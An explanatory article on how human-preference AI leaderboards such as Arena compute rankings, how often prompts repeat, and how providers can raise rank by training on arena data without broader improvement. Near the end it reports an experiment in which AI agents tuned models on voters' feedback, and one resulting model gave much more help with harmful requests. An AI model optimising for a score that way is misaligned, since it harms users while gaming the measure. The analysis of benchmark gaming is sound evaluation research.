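# Gaming of human-preference AI leaderboards, and sampling rules that resist it

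## How an arena turns votes into a ranking

A human-preference leaderboard ranks AI models by how often people prefer one model's answer to another's. People vote on a public website called an arena, where anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and pick the better one. Software then turns the votes into one score per model and ranks the models by score.

Arena is the best-known site of this kind. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley launched it as Chatbot Arena in April 2023. It was later renamed LMArena, then Arena in January 2026. Its text leaderboard of 22 November 2026 covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. The companies and laboratories that submit models, called providers, care a good deal about their rank, and some ways of raising it do little to make a model better at anything else. These methods exploit particular steps between the vote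 and the published rank, and the countermeasures change the same steps.

### One battle

Suppose a visitor wants a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler. Arena supplies no prompts, so she types her own request. The site sends it to two models from its pool and shows their answers side by side, without the models' names. She can vote for either answer, declare a tie, mark both as bad, or continue the conversation until she decides. The site reveals which models wrote the answers only after she votes.

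One such comparison is called a battle. In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that set out the platform's method, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues explained that they chose pairwise votes because a large crowd cannot easily keep to one grading scale, but anyone can say which of two answers they prefer. They also filter out conversations that name a model or its maker, since this would reveal the model's identity to the voter.

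In March 2026 Arena started converting a tenth of its direct chats, in which a user talks to a single model, into battles between two randomly drawn models. Votes from those sessions have counted since 12 May, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), but they had two biases. Users favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage when they came from the same company as the model used earlier in the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to its statistical fit to keep these biases out of the models' scores.

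### The Bradley–Terry fit

Simply counting wins would be unfair, because a model that meets weak opponents wins more often than an equally good model that meets strong ones. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every competitor one number, its strength, and predicts the outcome of a battle from the difference between two strengths. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

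P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Equal strengths give 50%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to every strength leaves all the predictions alone.

One consequence is that odds multiply along a chain, so if A beats B at 2 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, A should beat C at 4 to 1. In the data that Chiang and colleagues published, GPT-4 Turbo won 68% of its battles against an older GPT-4, which won 59% against Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B. These figures imply that GPT-4 Turbo should beat Mixtral about 75% of the time, and it did win 75% of their 1,192 battles. Other triples fit less well. Gemini Pro beat GPT-3.5 Turbo (54%), GPT-3.5 Turbo beat Claude 2.1 (51%), and Claude 2.1 beat Gemini Pro (58%). No ranking based on one strength per model can reproduce this cycle, though the last result rests on only 74 battles and may well be chance.

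The software looks for the set of strengths that makes the whole record of votes most probable. It does this by minimising a total penalty, to which each vote adds the negative logarithm of the probability that the current strengths give to its result. A win with a predicted probability of 90% adds 0.11, while an upset with a predicted probability of 10% adds 2.30 and so has a much larger effect on the estimated strengths of the two models involved.

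It also divides each penalty by the probability that the site picked that pair of models, so that a pair picked twice as often does not count twice as much. Arena concludes in its policy page, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, that its scores remain unbiased however often it samples each model. This claim covers only how models are paired, because the reweighting does not adjust for which prompts users submit or who votes.

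Published Arena scores stretch the strengths onto a scale from chess, on which 400 points mean odds of 10 to 1:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

One unit of strength comes to about 174 points. On 22 November Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527, and Meta's Muse Wonder stood fourth with 1,512. For that 15-point lead, 10^(−15/400) is about 0.917, and 1/1.917 is about 52.2%. In a thousand battles between the two, the leader would win about 522. A 100-point lead gives about 64%. Even Granite 4.1 8B, a small IBM model 222 points below the leader, should win more than a fifth of their battles. (Press reports often call these numbers Elo scores, after the chess system. Arena did once report Elo ratings, and Chiang and colleagues replaced them because Bradley–Terry strengths are better for statistical estimation.)

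A score from this fit applies beyond the arena only if the prompts and voters resemble the use the reader has in mind. The fit also pools votes from different months as if the model behind each label, the mix of prompts and the voters' tastes had stayed the same, and Arena itself noted that its converted chats shifted the mix towards longer and harder prompts. Finally, a chain of battles has to link every model to every other. If one group of models had never faced the rest, raising every score in that group by 200 points would fit the votes equally well.

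Chiang and colleagues point out that the estimates remain statistically well behaved even when the Bradley–Terry curve is the wrong shape, provided one computes the errors with a robust formula. This does not address the problem of unrepresentative prompts.

### Confidence intervals and the crowded top

Votes are noisy, so each score comes with a confidence interval. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source package behind the ranking, computes ratings with 95% intervals. If its assumptions held and the voting were rerun many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true score. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest on a Chinese technology site, lists the intervals and vote counts for 16 to 22 November. A few of its scores differ by a point from those on Arena's own page because scores change as votes arrive.

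| Place | Model | Arena score | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 1,527 ± 10 | 4,262 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 1,520 ± 5 | 27,193 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 1,513 ± 9 | 5,555 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (Meta) | 1,511 ± 6 | 16,158 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 1,506 ± 6 | 18,286 |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 1,504 ± 4 | 45,315 |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 1,503 ± 9 | 5,216 |
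| 8 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 1,503 ± 3 | 84,188 |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 1,503 ± 5 | 22,408 |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 1,501 ± 4 | 64,074 |

Intervals shrink slowly, roughly with the square root of the number of votes. Claude Opus 4.6 has about twenty times as many votes as Gemini 4 Carbon and an interval about a third as wide. Arena's policy allows it to list a model after 1,000 votes, though it usually waits for more. With 1,000 votes, ordinary sampling arithmetic gives an interval of roughly ±21 points, and that 42-point range is wider than the gap between first and tenth place.

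Arena publishes a rank spread beside each model's plain rank. The best rank in the spread is one plus the number of models whose entire interval lies above the model's own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose upper end lies above the model's lower end. Gemini 4 Neon's interval, for example, runs from 1,504 to 1,522. No other model's interval lies entirely above that, so Neon could be first. The intervals of all nine other models in the table extend above 1,504, so it could also be tenth. IT之家 reported in its headline that week that Neon had entered the list in third place, although the article adds that differences within the margin of error count as ties.

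The newest scores are no more spread out. In the following week's table from IT之家, third and fourth place both had 1,512 points. Narrower rankings can also be close, with one point separating first place from second in the software and IT category of Arena's text leaderboard of 22 November 2026.

With scores this close, a small distortion can change ranks. Suppose a provider tunes a model for the kinds of prompt that make up 5% of the traffic, and raises its win rate on them from 50% to 70% without changing its performance elsewhere. Its overall win rate against equal opponents rises from 50% to 51%, which adds about seven points to its score. In the table above, that would move the tenth model up to fifth.

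Chance moves scores by similar amounts. On Arena's leaderboard of 18 November 2026, Gemini 4 Neon had 1,518 points, five more than in IT之家's table for that week. More votes reduce chance errors but not the effect of tuning, so the interval narrows around a score that is still too high.

### Why providers care about rank

A high ranking brings good publicity. When Google's models took the top three positions in November, 杨 (2026) reported the sweep as news in *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* and counted two changes of leader in under two months. TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* describes Arena as the de facto public leaderboard for the leading language models, one that influences funding, product launches and press coverage.

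Arena has built a sizeable business on that position. It incorporated in April 2025. Since September 2025 it has sold AI Evaluations, a service that uses its visitors' feedback to analyse models in detail for laboratories and other companies (IT之家, *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元*, 2026). In January 2026 it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, nearly three times that of the previous May (Roof and Drew, *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*). Its revenue was then running at $30 million a year. By June the paid evaluations had raised that to $100 million (Constantin, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, 2026). In October the venture firms Lightspeed and Khosla led a further $200 million round at a valuation of $3.1 billion (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026).

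Arena sells services to some of the companies it ranks, which gives it a reason to keep them happy. It also has a reason to rank the companies honestly, since those customers would have little use for a leaderboard that nobody believed.

### What counts as gaming

Gaming means raising a model's rank without making the model correspondingly better for uses outside the arena. It need not be deliberate; a team that keeps whichever training run scores best on arena-like prompts may be gaming the leaderboard.

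When a provider tests an unreleased model on Arena, the company shares the conversations with the provider to help it improve the model. If the provider notices from them that its model muddles dates in Portuguese and fixes the fault, the model's rank may rise. That rise is deserved, because Portuguese speakers elsewhere get a better model too. But the provider could also find a riddle that arena visitors like to try and train the model to answer it well, which would gain the model some wins but hardly improve it otherwise.

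Most real cases will fall between these two, which is why the definition includes the word "correspondingly". If a change adds 30 points in the arena and the equivalent of 10 in comparable use elsewhere, the remaining 20 are overfitting to the arena. The model has improved more on the arena's prompts and voters than on the wider use they are meant to represent. The leaderboard doesn't show this split, so measuring it requires evidence from outside the arena.

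Fake votes also count as gaming, and Chiang and colleagues included techniques for detecting abnormal voting. Gaming through the model itself is harder to detect because every vote is genuine.

### Why live prompts looked safe

Arenas were meant to avoid contamination, a weakness of older tests. A typical benchmark such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many school and university subjects, has a fixed list of questions with known answers. Once the questions are public, they spread across the web, where providers gather training text, and a later model may recall an answer that it could not have worked out. Chiang and colleagues gave this as one of their reasons for building a live platform. A prompt that a visitor has just typed cannot have been in any model's training data, and there is no answer key to leak because the visitor judges the answers. Arena still makes a similar argument,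 saying in its October funding announcement, which IT之家 quoted, that fixed benchmarks stop working once a model detects that it is being tested.

Using new prompts prevents providers from gaining an advantage by memorising particular questions, as long as those prompts differ from earlier ones, but many are near-repeats. Even when every prompt is new, some subjects come up far more often than others, and voters tend to prefer certain styles of answer. A provider with enough past conversations can train for these patterns without knowing any future prompt.

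## How often prompts repeat, and how the mix changes

A provider can prepare for next month's prompts only if they resemble ones it has already seen. Two research teams, one working for Arena and the other led from Cohere, a company whose models Arena ranks, have counted how many prompts repeat earlier ones. Their percentages measure different things, even though some of the figures are similar, and the mix of languages and subjects was changing while the teams counted.

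### What counts as a repeat

The strictest test is an exact match, which counts two prompts as the same only if their text is identical. It misses rewordings, so "How many r's are in strawberry?" does not match "Count the r's in the word strawberry".

Researchers catch rewordings with text embeddings. An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If each list is treated as an arrow in space, the similarity of prompts a and b is the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

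similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bottom divides out the arrows' lengths. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0. The researcher picks a threshold and counts any pair that reaches it as near-duplicates. A threshold of 0.95 allows an angle of about 18 degrees and a threshold of 0.7 allows about 46, so pairs can be much less alike and still count at 0.7. Thresholds don't carry over between embedding models, because a pair that scores 0.7 with one may score 0.8 with another.

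The count of fresh prompts also depends on which earlier period the researcher searches. A prompt is fresh if it has no near-duplicate in that period, so a longer period gives more chances of a match. Searching only prompts that are at least a day old leaves out repeats from visitors who retype their own prompt within the hour.

### Arena's count

In *How Many User Prompts are New?*, Dunlap, Lu and colleagues examined 355,575 battles from May to December 2024. They matched prompts using an OpenAI embedding model and a similarity threshold of 0.7, which they chose by reading pairs and judging when both meant the same thing. About 75% of each day's prompts had no match on any earlier day. The share started at 100%, since the first prompts had nothing to repeat, and settled between 70% and 80%. The team expects it to stay there, though eight months is a short time in which to tell a stable level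 from a slow decline.

The true share of fresh prompts may have been lower, because the study seems to have used only a sample of Arena's traffic. It has about 1,450 battles a day, while *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used Arena's public battle log to put traffic in early August 2024 at about 5,800 a day. If Dunlap and colleagues did use a sample, some of their fresh prompts probably matched prompts they left out.

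Greetings such as "hi", in various languages, made up 2.1% of the data, and Arena removes duplicate greetings when it calculates rankings. Other repeats were stock test questions that visitors had found most models get wrong, such as the strawberry question or "what is bigger, 9.11 or 9.8". These questions become much more common when a new model appears. In the week of 8 August 2024, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the share of fresh prompts fell sharply and many of the most common prompts were versions of the strawberry question.

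Many other repeats came from people entering the same prompt several times in a day to see more models answer it. The published figures for these repeats contradict each other. Dunlap and colleagues first write that 65% of prompts had appeared before, counting same-day matches, and that 60% of these were repeats by the same user. They later write that removing a user's same-day repeats raises the share of unique prompts from 65% to 80%, but if 65% had appeared before, only 35% were unique.

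The second version fits the arithmetic better. If 35 of every 100 prompts are repeats and 60% of those, or 21, are removed, then 65 of the remaining 79 are unique. That is 82%, close to the published 80%. If 65 are repeats and 39 are removed, then 35 of the remaining 61 are unique, or 57%. So probably about 35% of prompts had an earlier match of any age, and about 25% had one from an earlier day. The copy of the study on Arena's current website still contains both versions.

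The team also found fewer than 1% of the arena's prompts in widely used benchmarks. To anticipate arena prompts, a provider therefore needs data from the arena itself.

### Cohere's count

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) used such data, from Cohere's log of the prompts its servers receive when the arena picks one of its models for a battle. The team used this log because Arena had already removed duplicates from the data sets it released. They analysed 197,217 single-turn conversations from November 2024 to April 2025, but left February out of the monthly figures because it had too little data.

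Removing duplicates shrank the data by 20.14% on average, and by 26.5% in March 2025. In January, 7.3% of December's prompts appeared again word for word. When the team also counted pairs with a similarity above 0.95, using Cohere's own multilingual embedding model, the figure rose only to 9%, so most of the repeats they found were exact copies.

The log contains only the prompts that reached Cohere's models, so it misses many repeats. Suppose a company receives a tenth of all prompts, and visitors ask one question once in December and once in January. If the company receives the January prompt, there is only a 10% chance that it also received the December one. If visitors asked the question 50 times in December, the chance that the company received it at least once that month is over 99%. A log like this therefore shows that nearly all the famous riddles repeat, but it misses most repeats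 of rarely asked questions.

The log may also exaggerate repetition within a month. A battle between two Cohere models sends the company the same prompt twice, and these battles are more common when Cohere has more models in the arena. Cohere was testing several private variants in March 2025, which could account for part of that month's peak. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between December and January.

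Arena's published reply disputed several claims in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, including its estimate of how much private testing helps, but not these counts.

### Why the two counts can't be compared

Comparing Arena's 25% of repeated prompts with Cohere's 20.14% or with the 9% is not a valid way to tell whether the two teams agree, because Arena used a much looser threshold and searched every earlier day, including the day before.

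The percentages also measure different things. If five people type "hello" on different days of one month, removing duplicates deletes four prompts and keeps one, although all five belong to a group of repeats. The figures for December and January give the share of old prompts that came back. If ten people ask a riddle in December and one person asks it in January, ten December prompts have recurred but only one January prompt is a repeat. A provider that wants to know how much of next month's traffic it has already seen needs the share of new prompts that match old ones, which is what Arena measured.

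A stricter definition of a repeated prompt gives a much smaller number. The public battle log marks only prompts that recur often, and Chen and colleagues found few votes on them.

Arena (2026) lists no new study of prompt freshness among its research posts from November 2025 to November 2026, so the best estimates of repetition are about two years old.

### Which repeats a provider could use

A provider gains little from knowing that many people will type "hi", because most models answer a greeting about equally well. If someone enters the same prompt five times in an hour, the provider has no time to train on it, but that person's taste counts five times.

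Stock test questions are more useful to a provider because it knows them in advance and visitors can easily see whether an answer is right. They are also most common around a release, when a new model is collecting its first votes. If they appear in 5% of the model's early battles against equal opponents, and training raises its win rate on them from 50% to 90%, it gains about 14 rating points. The advantage disappears once rival models answer correctly too.

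Rewordings help in the same way, since a model trained on one version of a riddle will usually solve another. Looser matches are harder to classify. Two requests for a cover letter might pass a threshold of 0.7 even though they need different letters. Training on the first would improve the model's cover letters in general, which people also want outside the arena, so much of the gain in rank would be deserved.

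Both studies may also count a prompt as new when it is another example of a common request, such as help with a bug in Python code. A provider could therefore learn more from old prompts than the share of repeats suggests.

### How languages have shifted

Soon after Arena's launch in 2023, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Chatbot Arena: Benchmarking LLMs in the Wild with Elo Ratings*, reported that most prompts were in English. Singh and colleagues followed the languages from April 2023 to January 2025:

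| Share of prompts | 2023 | Spring 2024 | Winter 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 1% (April) | 8.8% (April) | 15.7% (December) |
| Chinese | 5–7% | 16.4% (March) | 6.2% (January) |
| All languages except English | 23.9% (April) | not given | 43.5% (January) |

The caption to their chart gives the fall in English's share of prompts as "over 80% to nearly 50%". The last row of the table, which comes from their text, implies a smaller fall, from about 76% to 56.5%. Both are consistent with LMArena's July 2025 post *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which found more than 100 languages in recent prompts, with slightly more than half of the prompts in English.

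A language's share of prompts can also fall. The Chinese share peaked in the month when Arena introduced a separate leaderboard for Chinese prompts, and ten months later it had fallen by more than half. The new leaderboard may have caused part of this drift.

More recent figures exist only as running totals. On 22 November 2026, Arena's leaderboard for Russian prompts had 1,006,195 votes, about 10.9% of all votes on its text leaderboard. That total includes the early months, when few people wrote in Russian, so it doesn't give the current share, but it does put a rough upper limit on the average share since early 2025. Arena had about three million votes by then. Even if none of those were on Russian prompts, Russian would have averaged only about 16% of votes since, so its share has not kept growing as it did in 2024.

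These shifts matter for ranks because models' relative scores differ by language. Arena's full text leaderboard that day had Gemini 4 Neon and Muse Wonder tied at 1,512 points, but on Russian prompts alone Neon was 19 points ahead. If more Russian speakers came to the site, Neon would tend to pull ahead of Muse Wonder without any change to either model.

### How subjects have shifted

The subjects of prompts are harder to track than their languages because software has to sort the prompts into categories, and the software changes. For a July 2025 post, Arena compared prompts from its old website with prompts from the new one, launched on 27 May 2025. The shares of coding and of "hard prompts", Arena's label for demanding requests, rose substantially, while those of instruction following, mathematics and creative writing fell. Arena traced most of the drop in instruction following to a new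 labelling model, which applied that label less often.

The fall in mathematics reverses the steady rise that Singh and colleagues had described over the preceding period, when coding and longer conversations also rose steadily. But the July comparison can't separate changes over time from the effect of the new website, which may have attracted different visitors or encouraged different uses.

The new website changed the conversations. After voting, a visitor could ask a follow-up question, which went to two newly drawn models along with the winning answer from the previous round. About 30% of votes came from these later rounds. When Arena included them, the scores of all the Gemini models fell and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose. Arena also reported a shift towards longer and harder prompts when it began converting direct chats in 2026, and this change too came from the site's design.

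### How voters have shifted

Voters also seem to have raised their standards over time. Chen and colleagues studied 1,260,967 votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. This trend barely changed when they controlled for language, coding, mathematics and difficulty, and it also appeared when they compared each voter's votes with that voter's earlier ones.

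Voters' preferences between two answers were steadier. Among 2024 votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend, even though the mix of prompts was changing. This is some evidence that the drift did not upset the rankings in general. But the share is an average over many pairs of models, so one model's gains from the growth in Russian prompts could cancel out another's losses.

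### Why recent data are worth more

Enough prompts and visitors' habits carry over from one month to the next that last month's arena data is a useful guide for a provider. The mix of prompts also changes, which makes older data less useful.

A provider that trains on old data can misjudge the current arena, as the language figures illustrate. Matching the language mix of April 2023 would have given Russian about a sixteenth of the weight it had in December 2024. Matching that of March 2024 would have given Chinese more than two and a half times its share in January 2025. Stock questions also go out of date. An archive that ends before a riddle becomes popular contains few copies of it, and once every model can solve the riddle, a correct answer no longer wins votes. Voters also applied a lower standard when they chose "both are bad" in 2023 than they did a year later.

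Singh and colleagues conclude that a large sample of one month's prompts would help a developer do significantly better on the next month's. The counts of repeats make this plausible, but they don't show how quickly the advantage fades. Measuring that would require comparing how many of this month's prompts match one from last month with how many match one from a year ago, but neither team's data cover a full year.

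## How providers obtain arena data, and what training on it does

Some providers collect hundreds of thousands of arena prompts because their models take part in battles, while others have to ask Arena for a sample or wait for a public release. It is less clear how much this advantage raises a model's rank. The best-known experiment found a large gain from training on arena data, but it measured that gain on a substitute for the arena in which an AI model replaced the voters.

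### How prompts and votes reach a provider

A company that runs its models on its own servers receives the prompts from all their battles and, as Singh and colleagues point out, can keep them. Cohere's log held 567,319 entries, and they used part of it to count repeats. The calls that deliver the prompts don't include the vote, but follow-up questions on Arena's 2025 website came with the answer that had just won, so some calls also showed providers what voters liked.

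Providers get additional data from private tests. Arena shares the conversations from these tests with the provider after using software to remove personal and sensitive details. Each extra variant also brings more prompts to the provider's servers. When Cohere went from one private variant to three, its share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

Some developers publish their model's weights, the numbers that define it, and let other companies run it, so those companies receive the prompts. Under the policy that Singh and colleagues describe, these developers could ask Arena for 20% of the data from battles involving their models, including the votes. Cohere also asked, and received data on 43,729 battles from March 2024 to March 2025. Arena's current policy doesn't mention this allowance.

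Everyone else depends on the data Arena publishes. One public dataset contains about 106,000 battles from June to August 2024, with prompts, answers and votes, and a later one contains about 140,000. Arena has released about two million battle records, but about 90% of them include only the models, the result and labels for language and subject. Arena also publishes the data late, which matters because the mix of prompts keeps changing. Laboratories can pay for more data through Arena's AI Evaluations service.

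### Who receives how much

Singh and colleagues estimated how much data each provider received from the number of battles its models had played. OpenAI received 20.4% and Google 19.2%. Proprietary models as a whole received 61.4%, 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download, but often under a restrictive licence) received 29.7%, and 41 models with permissive open-source licences received 8.9%.

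These figures are shares of calls to models, which is why the three groups add up to 100%, although the paper describes them as shares of all prompts. Every battle sends one prompt to two models. If the pairing ignored who made the models, about 63% of battles (0.796²) would include no OpenAI model. OpenAI would then have received about 37% of all prompts, and Google about 35%.

The estimate could also be too high or too low for other reasons. The public records leave out private tests, so providers that tested many variants probably received more than their stated share. When another company hosts an open-weight model, the estimate credits the developer with prompts it may never have received. Google's open-weight Gemma models are counted in the 29.7% and probably also in Google's share.

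Arena objected that open models account for 40.9% in its official statistics, not the 8.8% it attributed to the paper, and that the calculation had left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. Most of this disagreement arises because Singh and colleagues counted open-weight models as a separate group. Their two open groups add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. Arena didn't specify in its reply what the 40.9% is a share of, but a share of battles fits better than a share of models, since the two open groups made up 51% of the models in the study (124 of 243).

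Arena is right that 8.9% would be a misleading figure for all downloadable models, but its correction doesn't change how concentrated the data are. Google and OpenAI together had 39.6% of the calls, slightly more than all 124 open models combined.

### The fine-tuning experiment

To measure the effect of training on arena data, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of the seven-billion-parameter base model used for some of Cohere's Command models, training each copy further on chosen examples. In the three runs, 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples came from arena battles. The rest came from Cohere's own collection, which covers instruction following, multilingual tasks, mathematics and code.

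Everything else stayed the same. Each run used about 166,000 examples (1,300 steps of 128 examples each). In the run with the most arena data, about 116,000 of those came from the arena. The team did not try to find the best settings or data mix.

They tested the models on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts that Arena's researchers selected from visitors' submissions for qualities such as complexity and the need for specialist knowledge. For each prompt, a judge model (here a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o), rather than human voters, compared the trained model's answer with one from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The team also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge exam, to see whether any gains extended beyond arena-style prompts.

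| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, which the paper's abstract reports as a relative gain of up to 112%. That percentage depends heavily on the opponent. If the judge's verdicts are treated as votes, the improvement is about 204 points on the chess-like scale. Against an opponent as strong as the first model, the same improvement would raise the win rate from 50% to about 76%, a relative gain of only 53%.

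The first 30% of arena data added about 154 points on that scale, and the next 40% added only about 50. The second gain is also less certain, because with 500 prompts, chance alone can move a win rate by about four percentage points either way.

Singh and colleagues call their estimate conservative, partly because some providers may have five to ten times as much arena data as the experiment used. The flattening suggests that adding more data of the same kind would bring smaller and smaller gains. A frontier model that already answers difficult prompts well might also gain less than a small base model did.

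### What the experiment leaves open

The three models scored within about two percentage points of one another on MMLU. The one with 30% arena data scored lowest, so accuracy didn't fall steadily as arena data increased. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains from arena data are highly specific and don't carry over to broader use.

But MMLU is a poor test of that, because it mostly tests whether a model can pick the right fact or work out a short problem. A model could learn to write much better letters, explanations and code advice without scoring any higher. A fairer test would use the same judge on open-ended prompts from outside the arena, such as those in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. If the arena-trained models won just as often there, the arena data would have made them better assistants in general.

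Better answers in the arena training data might also explain part of the gain. The team describes the arena examples only as samples from battles, and many models in those battles are far stronger than a seven-billion-parameter one. Training a small model to copy their answers could improve it on all sorts of requests. The team could have separated this effect from that of the prompts by having one model answer both arena prompts and ordinary prompts, then training on each set.

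Arena raised a different objection, that the experiment doesn't support a claim of a 112% gain on the live arena because Arena-Hard is a static set of 500 items with an AI judge and no human labels. Arena is right. The abstract says the gain was on Arena-Hard, but a reader could easily mistake it for a gain in the rankings.

Singh and colleagues had a reason to use Arena-Hard as a stand-in for the arena, since its results have a 98.6% correlation with the arena's own ranking. The two agree about which models are better across a varied group, but they may not still agree after someone trains a model on data from the source of Arena-Hard's prompts, because Arena-Hard's judge may reward a change that voters hardly notice.

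Both sides have a stake in the answer. Singh, Nan and several of their co-authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses, and Arena's business depends on trust in its rankings. The paper states that data access and private testing "result in overfitting". In a heading in their NeurIPS conference slides, Singh, Nan and colleagues use the more cautious phrase "overfitting risk", which the experiment supports better. It shows that a provider can improve a lot on difficult arena prompts, at least by the judge's scores, by replacing a modest amount of its usual training data with arena data, which gives providers a good reason to try it.

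### A test with human votes

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2026 experiment with real voters. Ten AI agents, each running on a different model, had six days to train the same NVIDIA base model into an assistant. People then compared the ten assistants in a small arena at a conference and online. Each agent received the battles and votes involving its own assistant, typically a few hundred, and had three more days to improve it. New votes in a second arena measured the outcome.

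NVIDIA's own chat version of the model was a fixed reference in both arenas. With ratings adjusted for answer length and formatting, eight of the ten models narrowed the gap to it, and the median gain was 28 points. A model with a 28-point lead wins about 54% of battles. Benchmark results barely changed, and their changes had no clear relation to the changes in human ratings (correlation −0.19).

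The levels had been much more closely related than the changes. In the first stage, benchmark progress and human ratings had a correlation of 0.73 across the ten models. A benchmark can therefore be a fair guide to which of several models people prefer, but a poor guide to whether they like a model better after further training. Similarly, a gain on Arena-Hard may not mean a gain in the arena.

The votes may not have caused the improvement, because every agent also had three extra days of training. Huang and colleagues could have separated the two effects by giving some agents the extra training without the votes. The first arena's ratings were also based on only 795 votes, and all ten gaps depend on the same reference model. If that model was rated too high by chance in the first arena, all ten gaps would have tended to shrink in the second.

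The lack of benchmark gains also doesn't prove that the agents overfitted. The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash improved the most, going from 207 points behind the reference to 35 behind, while its median answer grew from 61 tokens (words or parts of words) to 508. People outside the arena might well have found the very short answers unsatisfactory too. But the model trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash gave much more help with harmful requests after the second round, and its score on a test of such requests rose from 2.6 to 24.5.

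### Memorising, matching and imitating

A provider with old prompts can train on them directly and hope that visitors ask the same things again. Consider a hypothetical case in which 9% of next month's prompts repeat earlier ones, about the rate that Singh and colleagues found between December 2024 and January 2025. Suppose tuning raises the model's win rate on those prompts by 20 percentage points and changes nothing else. Against an equal opponent, its overall win rate becomes

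50% + 0.09 × 20 = 51.8%

and its Arena score rises by

400 × log₁₀(51.8 / 48.2) ≈ 12 points.

Training on arena data can move a model up several places at the top of the leaderboard, but the gain is limited. If the model won every comparison on a repeated prompt, its overall win rate would be 54.5%, a gain of about 31 rating points. The real gain would be smaller, because some of the repeated prompts are greetings.

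Memorised prompts probably explain little of the 26.4-percentage-point rise in win rate in the fine-tuning experiment. For memorisation to explain the whole rise, the model would have had to go from winning 23.5% of the time to winning every time on more than a third of the test prompts. Some Arena-Hard prompts may have had near-duplicates in the training data, but it's unlikely that so many did.

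A second approach is to match the arena's mix of topics. The provider sorts arena prompts by language and subject and gives its training data similar proportions. The training examples can come from anywhere, so the provider needs only a good description of the traffic. This approach can help on prompts that nobody has asked before. If it raised the model's win rate against an equal opponent from 50% to 52% across all prompts, the model would gain about 14 rating points, slightly more than in the example with repeats.

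The provider could also generate synthetic training data by showing a language model some arena prompts, asking it for many more of the same kind, and having a strong model write the answers. Singh and colleagues note that a small subset of arena data can be enough for this. A provider with only a public dataset could therefore partly make up for its disadvantage, though its synthetic prompts would reflect older traffic. Someone searching its training data for copied arena prompts might find none.

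Matching and imitating can also be honest ways to improve a model, because many arena requests resemble those of other users. But a provider that shifted training time from long documents to arena-style riddles, for example, could gain rank while its model became less useful at work.

### Laboratories that report using arena data

Singh and colleagues think providers are probably actively using their arena data, because a high rank is valuable. This is an inference from the providers' motive, but some technical reports do list arena data among their training material.

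NVIDIA used arena data at two stages when it trained a small model in 2025. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the company's engineers took prompts from WildChat and from a dataset by LMSYS, the group that launched Chatbot Arena, and had other models write new answers for fine-tuning. They then trained a reward model, which scores answers so that another model can learn to produce higher-scoring ones. Its training data included part of the public arena dataset of about 140,000 battles. In the next stage, they trained Nemotron on the same set of prompts, using the reward model's scores.

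The second stage uses votes directly. A reward model trained on arena visitors' preferences can score answers to prompts that no visitor typed. But Nemotron's reward model was also trained on other preference data, and NVIDIA added a bonus for shorter answers, so Nemotron wasn't trained only to please arena voters.

Nemotron scored 72.1% on the hard prompts in the second version of Arena-Hard, against 49.6% for a Qwen model of similar size from Alibaba. Qwen led on the creative writing prompts, which are scored separately, by 66.0% to 63.2%. Each model led on one of two other tests of how well models follow instructions. The two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to show what the arena data contributed.

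*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the report on a later NVIDIA model, describes reusing Nemotron 3 Nano's dataset for training with a reward model, including its arena portion. Both reports disclose using data that Arena had made public. They don't show what other providers do with the prompts that reach their own servers.

Large gains on Arena-Hard are also possible without arena prompts in the final training stage. For that stage, *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly documented training recipe, used 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF instead of an arena dataset that was also considered. HH-RLHF is an older public collection of conversations about helpful and harmless behaviour. An open reward model scored the answers, with a penalty for excessive length. The model's score on Arena-Hard's hard prompts rose from 83.1% to 89.1%, and its creative-writing score from 38.6% to 53.0%.

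The reward model may have learned from arena votes, so arena data may still have contributed to the gains. But a jump on Arena-Hard is weak evidence that a provider trained on arena prompts, because ordinary training for better open-ended answers can also produce one.

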